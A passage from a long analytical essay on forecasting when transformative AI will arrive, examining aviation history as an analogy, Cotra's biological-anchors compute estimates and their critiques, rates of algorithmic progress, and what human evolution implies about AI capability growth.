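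Hobbs warns against comparing the Wrights' engine with Manly's as feats of engineering, because the Wrights wanted an engine they could build quickly and cheaply, while Manly wanted extraordinary performance. That is fair to the builders, but Kokotajlo's forecast uses power per pound, so comparing the engines on that measure is still relevant.

Samuel Langley tested his Aerodrome twice in 1903. Both times, according to the Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)*, it caught on its launcher and fell into the Potomac. The second attempt was on December 8, and the Wrights flew on December 17. The National Air and Space Museum's *Langley Aerodrome A* says the aircraft failed because Langley simply enlarged his models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. Monash University says he spent too much time on propulsion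 and too little on the stresses on the machine.

Kokotajlo is right that insight determined who flew first, since the Wrights won with a much worse engine. But their success makes it hard to believe that flight had to wait until 1903 for a better engine. Hobbs recounts that in September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that people already knew how to build engines light enough to fly, and that several builders had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower. The engine that flew at Kitty Hawk weighed nearly 12 pounds per horsepower. Langley had concluded by 1891 that existing machinery could hold a heavy body in the air and drive it forward, though he left open how to guide it.

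Some older engines appear to have produced even more power for their weight. Hiram Maxim, who built a huge steam-powered flying machine in the 1890s, got 362 horsepower from two engines that together weighed 640 pounds, according to his account in *The Vertical Type*. That is 0.57 horsepower per pound, more than Manly's engine produced. But the weight leaves out the boiler and the water, so the figure considerably overstates the power-to-weight ratio of the full steam system.

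A weaker version of Kokotajlo's claim still holds. No amount of insight would have produced a powered airplane in 1850 without a light engine, so engines set the earliest possible date. The wait after that depended on how fast people solved the other problems. For flight the wait was short, perhaps ten years. Some evidence suggests it would have been short even without the Wrights. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew near Paris in 1906, two years before the brothers' first public flights in France, although European builders had heard about the Wrights' gliders by then. Shorty and Longs disagree about whether the wait will be short for AI, and the graph of engines can't show which of them is right.

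### What the Wrights worked on

Hobbs says the Wrights regarded control as the basic problem of flight and began with gliders because gravity was the cheapest and most reliable source of power. They used a wind tunnel to find good wing shapes. They started on the engine only around Christmas 1902, when the rest of the design was settled, and had it running about two months later. They had aimed for an engine of 8 horsepower.

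The Wrights could fly with so little power because the rest of the machine was good. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* credits the design to the brothers' wind-tunnel models and glider tests, and the National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer* describes the airplane as largely an extension of the gliders, with more wing area to carry the engine. The brothers also designed each propeller blade as a rotating wing, and *Wright Engines & Props* reports that the propellers turned 66% of the energy they received into thrust, which was remarkable for the time. The Flyer weighed about 750 pounds in flight and the Aerodrome about 830, so the Wrights flew with roughly a quarter of the power per pound of aircraft that Langley had available.

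Better design lowers the engine power that flight requires, which is a problem for any forecast based on a single threshold. Kokotajlo notes that fit people produce only about a tenth as much power per unit of muscle as birds do. Yet in 1979 a cyclist pedaled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. The aircraft was made of far lighter materials than the Wrights could buy. Depending on how much its designers know, a tenth of bird power can be enough for an aircraft to fly, or several times as much can be too little. Algorithmic progress likewise lowers the computing power that AI requires, so human-level AI could arrive well before or well after the brain-and-lifetime milestone.

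Aviation and AI also differ in a way that favors Shorty. The Wrights could study control for years without an engine by gliding down sand dunes. AI researchers have no comparable substitute for compute, and many of the methods that matter for large models are hard to test on small ones. If insight about AI depends on compute, insight and compute should arrive closer together than insight and engine power did in aviation.

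### Can power replace insight?

Kokotajlo believes that flight would have come eventually even without the Wrights' ideas, because a strong enough engine makes the problem easier. As power grows, he argues, more designs work, including crude ones that are easy to find. He doesn't claim that power rescues a bad design, and Leonardo's flying machine would still have failed with an engine 100 times as strong. He argues that the same goes for AI. If a network the size of a brain proves too hard to get right, developers can make it ten times as large, train it ten times as long and try again.

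Kokotajlo's illustration was a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip, a low center of gravity and a small steerable propeller. It would not have worked, because a low center of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright. The rotors tilt with the body, so nothing pulls it back. He later admitted the error and called it embarrassing because the example contradicted the point it was meant to illustrate, but he still thinks the point is sound.

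The mistake is revealing because it concerns control, the problem that the Wrights put first. A crude experiment on control came in 1914, when the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss got the Aerodrome out of storage. The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* describes how he gave it his own system of controls and reshaped its propellers. The old engine could produce only two-thirds of its 1903 power, and a later version of the machine had an 80-horsepower engine. The Aerodrome did get into the air, which is some evidence in favor of relying on engine power, but its pilots could turn it by only a few degrees. Ten years earlier, the Wrights had circled a field four times with 18 horsepower.

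The case for brute force is stronger for AI than it was for airplanes in one respect. Scaling laws show that larger networks trained on more data predict better with no change of design, and nothing like that was true of airplanes with larger engines. But a network ten times as large, trained for ten times as long, needs about 100 times as much compute, and nobody can repeat that increase many times.

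### Nuclear fusion and a fair sample

Flight is a single case that Kokotajlo chose. One reader replied with nuclear fusion, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Stars prove that fusion works. Someone reasoning like Shorty in the 1950s could have named temperature and pressure as the key variables, expected stronger magnets to control the hot gas, and predicted power stations soon after. Experimental reactors became hotter than the center of the Sun decades ago, but no power station runs on fusion.

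Shorty can answer that temperature was the wrong variable. A fusion reactor's performance depends on the combination of temperature, gas density and how long the reactor keeps its heat in, and no machine has got far enough on all three to run a power station. That is true, but it weakens Shorty's argument, because physicists can calculate what a fusion reactor needs and nobody can do that for human-level AI. Size and training time might be the right variables, or they might, like temperature, be insufficient on their own. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he gave no argument for choosing them.

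Fusion has no biological counterpart, so it doesn't show what usually happens when engineers try to do something that animals or plants already do. Flight may be an unusually easy case, because it evolved several times and human intelligence evolved once. Kokotajlo asks for a proper study of technologies that have biological counterparts, and says that if flight proved typical of them, that would be strong evidence that transformative AI is near.

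The study would include cameras and eyes, as well as solar panels and leaves. The researchers would have to choose their cases before looking up any dates. They would also have to take each key variable from what engineers wrote before the invention, because hindsight makes it easy to pick one that fits. For each case, they would record when machines matched the living version on that variable and when the first useful machine appeared. The most important cases would be machines that matched nature on the supposed key variable and still didn't work. People forget these failures, and a sample without them would make Shorty's kind of argument look right in every case.

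## Brains and evolution as yardsticks for computing power

Kokotajlo doesn't say how much computing power it would take to train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. Other forecasters have tried to estimate this. They start from a biological anchor, an estimate of the compute human-level AI needs, based on a brain, a lifetime of learning or evolution. They then estimate when developers will be able to afford that much compute. The forecast date therefore depends on the biological anchor and on how fast computing gets cheaper and AI methods improve.

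### What a brain computes

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimates. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. Moravec put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. A similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children* had given 10¹³, which he expected a supercomputer to reach by 2010. Supercomputers passed both figures before 2010, but none was intelligent.

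In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander relays the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that Moravec ignored training. Training a network takes far more computation than using it to answer a question, so a computer fast enough to run a mind may be much too slow to train one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power more carefully in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods scales up from the retina, as Moravec's did. Another counts synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given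 the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. His main range spans a factor of 10,000, and it doesn't measure how hard the right software is to find.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on Carlsmith's work. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

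The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she admits is somewhat arbitrary, because AI learns less efficiently than people. GPT-3 processed as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start life with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like.

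Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor because it made transformative AI too cheap. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have spent that much or far more, and she thought they would already have done so if that were enough to build transformative AI.

Three of the anchors imagine a neural network that runs on ten times as much computation as the brain and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra calculates the compute for training it as follows:

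training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

She takes the number of data points from a scaling law, in which it rises with the number of parameters. The middle factor, which she calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience a model needs before feedback shows whether it is doing better or worse. That feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company.

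If the network needs one data point per parameter, training at a horizon of one second takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At a horizon of five years, it takes 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's own median estimates run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and she named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. She expected short-horizon models to be able to handle customer service calls and write routine code, but she thought transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection took whole generations to test, such as learning new skills quickly.

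The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, about 750 million, one for each byte of information in human DNA. It treats evolution as a search among compact instructions for building brains, a much smaller set than all possible brains. With one data point per parameter and a five-year horizon, this comes to about 10³³ FLOP. Cotra was skeptical. She supposed that a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might learn new video games as well as a person does. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the anchor were right, such a model should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had one.

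The evolution anchor is the highest. Animals have had nerve cells for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times too high.

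| Anchor | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ (10²⁴ before adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | from about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | in between | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | up to about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments of how likely each hypothesis is, and they add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the other 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are too low.

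Even the evolution anchor may leave out some of the computation required. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their nerve cells, just as AlphaGo needs a Go board to play on. Simulating a world as crude as the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the computation required, while simulating a detailed Earth might multiply it enormously.

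Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, found it hard to make progress on that question and instead estimated an upper limit on the total from the energy that Earth has received from the Sun. They calculated how much computation that energy could have powered at the efficiency of a human brain or body. Their limits, 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, are slightly below Cotra's figure. Given the many orders of magnitude involved, the estimates roughly agree on the computation done by nerve cells, but the computation needed to simulate a suitable world remains unknown.

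### From an amount of compute to a date

Cotra then estimated how fast the gap would close. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending could eventually rise to 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that methods would improve by very roughly 30% a year. According to Alexander's 2022 summary, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

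A simplified example shows what drives the date. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ with the methods of that year, which leaves a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, whereas it really grew 10.7-fold. The number of years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

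- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 is about 22 years, which leads to 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 is about 12 years, which leads to 2032.

Cotra's median is later than 2042 because growth in her model slows down once spending becomes a noticeable share of the economy.

The choice of anchor also matters, but less than one might expect from such huge numbers. A target 1,000 times as high moves the date about five years later at the slower growth rate and three years later at the faster one. At 10.7-fold annual growth, even the evolution anchor would be reached 17 or 18 years after GPT-3. Nobody knows whether growth can continue at that rate for so long.

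### Can a brain's computation be a guide to AI's?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which is mostly a dialogue between him and people who make such forecasts. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. Flight is a fair parallel, since nobody could have calculated an airline's fuel use from how much seabirds eat.

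Cotra knew the two were different and tried to correct for it. She used an informal comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This correction would work if AI were about as inefficient as other technology. But each range spans two orders of magnitude, which leaves much of Yudkowsky's objection unanswered.

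David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a further problem with Cotra's estimate, and Alexander reprinted his argument in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's reference points included artificial kidneys, solar panels and a computer chip. Most of them had nothing to do with the state of AI methods in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would reach about the same estimate. But the estimate is meant to be of the compute needed with 2020 methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 billion in twenty years. An estimate that stays about the same throughout that time can be right for only a small part of it, and the comparisons with kidneys and leaves don't show which part.

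This is the most damaging criticism of the biological half of the forecast. It also makes Yudkowsky's complaint more precise, because the missing information is how good the methods are, and we can't learn that from a brain.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended Cotra. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that most of Yudkowsky's criticisms target assumptions she explicitly does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the method is useful for setting limits on the date, which is a more defensible use. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a search on the same scale should be able to do it again, and anyone who thinks AI will need even more compute has to explain why. But whether the evolution anchor works as an upper limit still depends on Sempere's question of how much compute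 it would take to simulate the world.

Yudkowsky offered an anchor of his own, with some embarrassment. He placed the compute needed for training between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. He suggested that new methods would move AI from the evolution end of the range toward the childhood end. The range, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, is too wide to use for predicting a decade, which he wasn't trying to do. He suspected that forecasts of this kind come out about thirty years ahead whatever the method, and Cotra's median was 32 years ahead.

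### One or two inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's long report depends mostly on one assumption, that computing power will keep growing exponentially. It did so for decades under Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. If that growth continues, developers will eventually have enough computing power for any anchor.

In the simplified example, if physical computing power had stopped growing in 2020 and methods had kept improving by 30% a year, closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 105 years instead of 22. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits Earth, and that Cotra's report is useful once one grants them. But an end to exponential growth in computing is far more likely than a meteor strike.

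nostalgebraist also pointed, almost in passing, at the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. They found that the newest could match the oldest with 44 times less compute, which means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 68% a year. Cotra adjusted this downward. Large groups of researchers had been competing on that exact task, and she thought progress toward transformative AI, which nobody could measure directly, would be slower.

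Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research showed that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot to discover, than on easy ones. Matching a 2012 network at image recognition had become an easy task.

### The record so far

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander blames the late date mainly on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for recent years was 200%, or threefold. Physical compute also grew faster than she expected, by a factor of 3.6 a year. (Her forecast used the same figure for physical compute and algorithms combined.) On these rounded figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of her error in the growth rate. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would bring the date in the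 simplified example forward from 2042 to 2033.

Others have made the full correction. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander is impressed that the model gives a plausible answer once its inputs are right. But he calls 2030 plausible because it matches what forecasters expected in early 2026, and those forecasts could also be wrong.

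A reply on LessWrong argues that the method itself failed. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses give a typical total error of less than fivefold. The method doesn't work when nobody understands one of the quantities, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if none of them is connected to how AI develops. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, in which worms account for almost all of the estimated computation. Alexander had pointed out that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the median. The critic responds that a method that produces absurd numbers at the extremes is suspect in the middle too.

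They also disagree about whether AI has changed in the way Yudkowsky expected. He thought some new approach would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander sees no such break, because progress has stayed fairly smooth. The critic suggests that test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on each answer, is such a break. OpenAI's earlier models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still far better. Cotra's model doesn't account for this kind of gain. One can keep the framework by counting the gain as algorithmic progress after the fact, but any unexpected gain could be counted that way, so the category isn't much help in predicting them.

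The economic half of the forecast did well. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The tournament's median forecast was that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra's forecast was $1 billion by 2025. Alexander considers Cotra close to right. The tournament forecasts were much too low, even though the participants had two more years of evidence.

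The biological half of Cotra's model has much less support. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* model keeps her treatment of spending, hardware and algorithms but drops the biological anchors. It instead uses scaling laws to set an upper limit on the compute that transformative AI needs, so this estimate is at least based on measurements of AI systems.

### How fast do methods improve?

Alexander's threefold figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper, the source of the sixfold estimate, puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It gives each model a number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve based on the difference between these numbers, with a score of 50% when they are equal. The paper rates GPT-4.5's ability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train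 GPT-5.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and physical compute grows 3.6-fold, effective compute grows almost 22-fold a year, and the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in nine years. MIRI's estimates of algorithmic gains, which are 16-fold and higher, would shorten that time.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter notes that the company's largest models may be exceptions. If a model needed less compute than people thought, better methods must explain more of its ability. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps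 the most important resource for AI research.

That last point makes it risky to treat compute and algorithms as two separate growth rates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a change in network design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from having more compute.

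Whitfill and colleagues link algorithmic progress to compute so closely that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. If spending on compute slows and algorithmic progress slows with it, a corrected version of Cotra's forecast could be too early because of the same error that made the original too late.

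So far the change has been in the other direction. Cotra, now at METR, returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, showing how well each predicts code it has not seen before. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The rate changed in February 2026, the month in which Alexander wrote that progress had been smooth. Prediction error and effective compute are different measures, and a few months of data from one company may mislead. Still, the acceleration is a reason to doubt any forecast that extends a single growth rate for twenty years.

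### Have models passed the lifetime anchor?

In physical compute, models have passed Cotra's unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵. But if the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of computation comes to 10²² FLOP, which GPT-3 passed in 2020. At the top of the range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models from 2026 used less than that.

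PaLM could explain simple jokes and solved 58% of a set of grade-school math problems, which was impressive in 2022 but far from human-level AI. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Understanding AI reports 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Although the two models are on either side of 10²⁴ FLOP, this jump is weak evidence of a threshold there. Guessing earns 25% on the test and errors in the questions keep legitimate scores below about 93%, so any steadily improving series of models would rise sharply somewhere in between. Epoch AI's combined scale, which avoids this problem, shows ability rising in a roughly straight line over time.

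Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷ is a fairer test, but it assumes 2020 methods, so the training compute of newer models has to be converted. If methods improved by 30% a year, a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to one trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ using 2020 methods, which is still below the anchor. If they improved threefold a year, the equivalent is 7 × 10²⁸, and if sixfold, 5 × 10³⁰, close to the short-horizon anchor. By either of Epoch AI's estimates, models are well past the adjusted anchor. If the lifetime hypothesis were right, Cotra would have expected transformative AI by now with a probability of more than one half, but the world economy is growing nowhere near 30% a year.

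The models have done better than that suggests, with time horizons approaching a day by early 2026. Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, while METR's is how long a task takes a person. Alexander confuses the two when he infers that AI has ruled out Cotra's short-horizon anchor because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and the world has not been transformed. Models trained mostly by predicting the next word, a horizon of a second or less in Cotra's sense, can now do skilled work that takes people hours. This is evidence that short-horizon training can produce much of the ability needed for such work, and evidence against the view that the work requires as much computing power as the long-horizon or evolution anchors estimate.

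It is much weaker evidence for the lifetime anchor. The compute that trained PaLM in 2022 would train a far better model in 2026, so 10²⁴ FLOP can't be a fixed threshold. A direct test would be to train the best possible model each year with 10²⁴ FLOP and record what it could do. If these models stopped improving well short of human ability, the anchor would be too low, at least for the methods found so far. If they matched people on most intellectual tasks, a lifetime's worth of computation would be enough.

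## What the evolution of intelligence suggests about AI

Cotra used evolution to estimate how much computation AI might require, but others use it as a precedent for how ability grows. Some point to how quickly our ancestors pulled ahead of other apes and expect AI to make a similar leap. Others argue that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers can too. Researchers also disagree about whether a machine has to learn the way animals do.

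### From chimpanzees to people

According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect sudden leaps in AI usually cite human evolution as evidence. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet people build telescopes and semiconductors, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. If tripling the size of a brain made that much difference, a modest increase in the scale of an AI system might bring an enormous jump in ability.

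Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws a different lesson from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He says the human brain is about four times as large, but thinks better "cognitive algorithms" explain most of the gap in ability. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. He argues that if enlarging that brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, the evolutionary path would have been much shorter. He also sees no sign of diminishing returns, such as each further improvement taking ten times as long as the last. This evolutionary evidence is his first reason for thinking that an AI able to improve its own algorithms could gain a great deal quickly. It gives little support to the view that scale alone will produce a leap.

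The economist Robin Hanson places the same events in a longer series: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. Each began a period of faster growth. Hanson argued in 2008 that another might be due, with a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky objects that everyone who reasons this way picks different precedents and gets a different answer. This is a good objection to Hanson's numbers, but the chimpanzee argument is no more reliable, since it is based on a single case.

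The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found evidence that size matters more than Yudkowsky thinks. She dissolves brains into a uniform soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. Her method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human, roughly the number expected for a primate with a brain as large as ours. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many. Our ancestors apparently gained neurons at the usual primate rate as their brains grew. But counting cells doesn't show how they connect, and Yudkowsky's better algorithms could lie in the connections.

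At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on which hominids fall along a steeper line than mammals in general. The LessWrong post *an observation on self play* interprets this to mean that nature has several scaling laws and that AI researchers have identified only the first scaling law for AI.

The graph has logarithmic axes, so the slope of a line is the exponent relating brain mass to body mass. With a slope of 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy has a brain about 5.6 times as heavy. Between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the brain roughly tripled while the body grew by perhaps half, which gives a strikingly steeper slope of about 2.7. However, neither axis measures ability, and nothing in AI corresponds to body mass. The slide illustrates that a long-standing regularity can have an exception, but it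 isn't evidence about which new method would produce one in AI, or when.

Developers have in effect tested the simplest version of the chimpanzee argument many times. Tripling both a network's size and its training data takes about nine times the compute, and by Alexander's figures effective compute has grown by at least that much every year. The models have improved a great deal, but no single year's gain resembles the gap between chimpanzees and people. So tripling the scale doesn't always produce a leap of that size. Such a leap could still occur at some particular scale, but the comparison gives no indication of which one.

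### Culture and what evolution selected for

Differences between individual brains may explain only part of the gap. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe much of their success to knowledge that builds up over generations. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel summarizes one of Henrich's examples. Someone living in the Arctic has to know how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat without getting poisoned. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so young hunters copy their elders and occasionally improve on what they learned.

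A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues fits this account. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern adult therefore overstates how much of the difference is due to the adult's brain, because the adult has learned a lot from other people.

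In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is a very bad guide to AI training, because an animal starts learning from scratch, takes billions of small learning steps and dies before evolution makes one further adjustment. Once our ancestors could pass on what they had learned, progress was bound to speed up enormously. AI developers can already build on earlier training, because they can train each new model on the same human texts as the last one and on the outputs of older models. If Pope is right, AI already has most of what culture gave our ancestors, so it has no comparable leap ahead of it.

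Patel put this to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy agreed only in part. He said that language models absorbed human culture but had none of their own, and that no model was writing books for other models to learn from. If models begin to accumulate knowledge this way, they could still get the kind of boost Henrich describes.

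The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology, and that the ability to do science was a by-product. Chimpanzees are bad at engineering because their ancestors were never selected for it, so their brains may be no guide to what a system of that size could do if someone designed it to be useful. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo quotes Christiano's conclusion that features nobody is optimizing often change rapidly, but that people building AI will optimize for usefulness, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

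Translation and code-completion software were worth paying for long before AI approached human level, as Christiano's explanation predicts. Ngo asks whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, it didn't evolve because there was too little selection pressure for it. AI developers could miss a similar change because they optimize for what they can measure, and capabilities could then jump suddenly when somebody finds it.

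An experiment could separate the effects of culture from those of brainpower by keeping the model the same. Researchers would give thousands of copies a shared library to read and edit, let them work for months, and compare the last copies with the first. A large improvement would favor Henrich's explanation. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the ability to benefit from the library appears gradually or all at once, and the chimpanzee argument depends on the answer.

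### If blind evolution could do it

Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that evolved intelligence should give us great confidence that we can build it soon, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
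3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before long.

They accept the first step and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are at solving problems that evolution has solved, and the argument itself provides no evidence of that. Someone who was already confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution. Another version relies on rerunning evolution on a computer instead of on engineers' ingenuity, but Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a straightforward simulation would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law could supply.

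Most of the paper is about the second step, which doesn't follow from the first, though it seems to. Suppose that intelligence evolves on most planets with life in one universe, but on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in another. In both universes, every civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution produced its intelligence. This is an observation selection effect: we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

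Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. A person who learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms must then judge how the coin landed.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% are. The odds are 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.
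- The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favors hypotheses with more people in them. She starts with odds of 100 to 1 for tails, her room number cancels this out, and heads and tails end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument because it favors universes with more observers like us, and a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more of them. This effect outweighs almost any evidence from biology. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it exists. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to such conclusions. Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the mere fact that we evolved, so we have to look for evidence elsewhere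 in the history of life.

### Flight evolved several times

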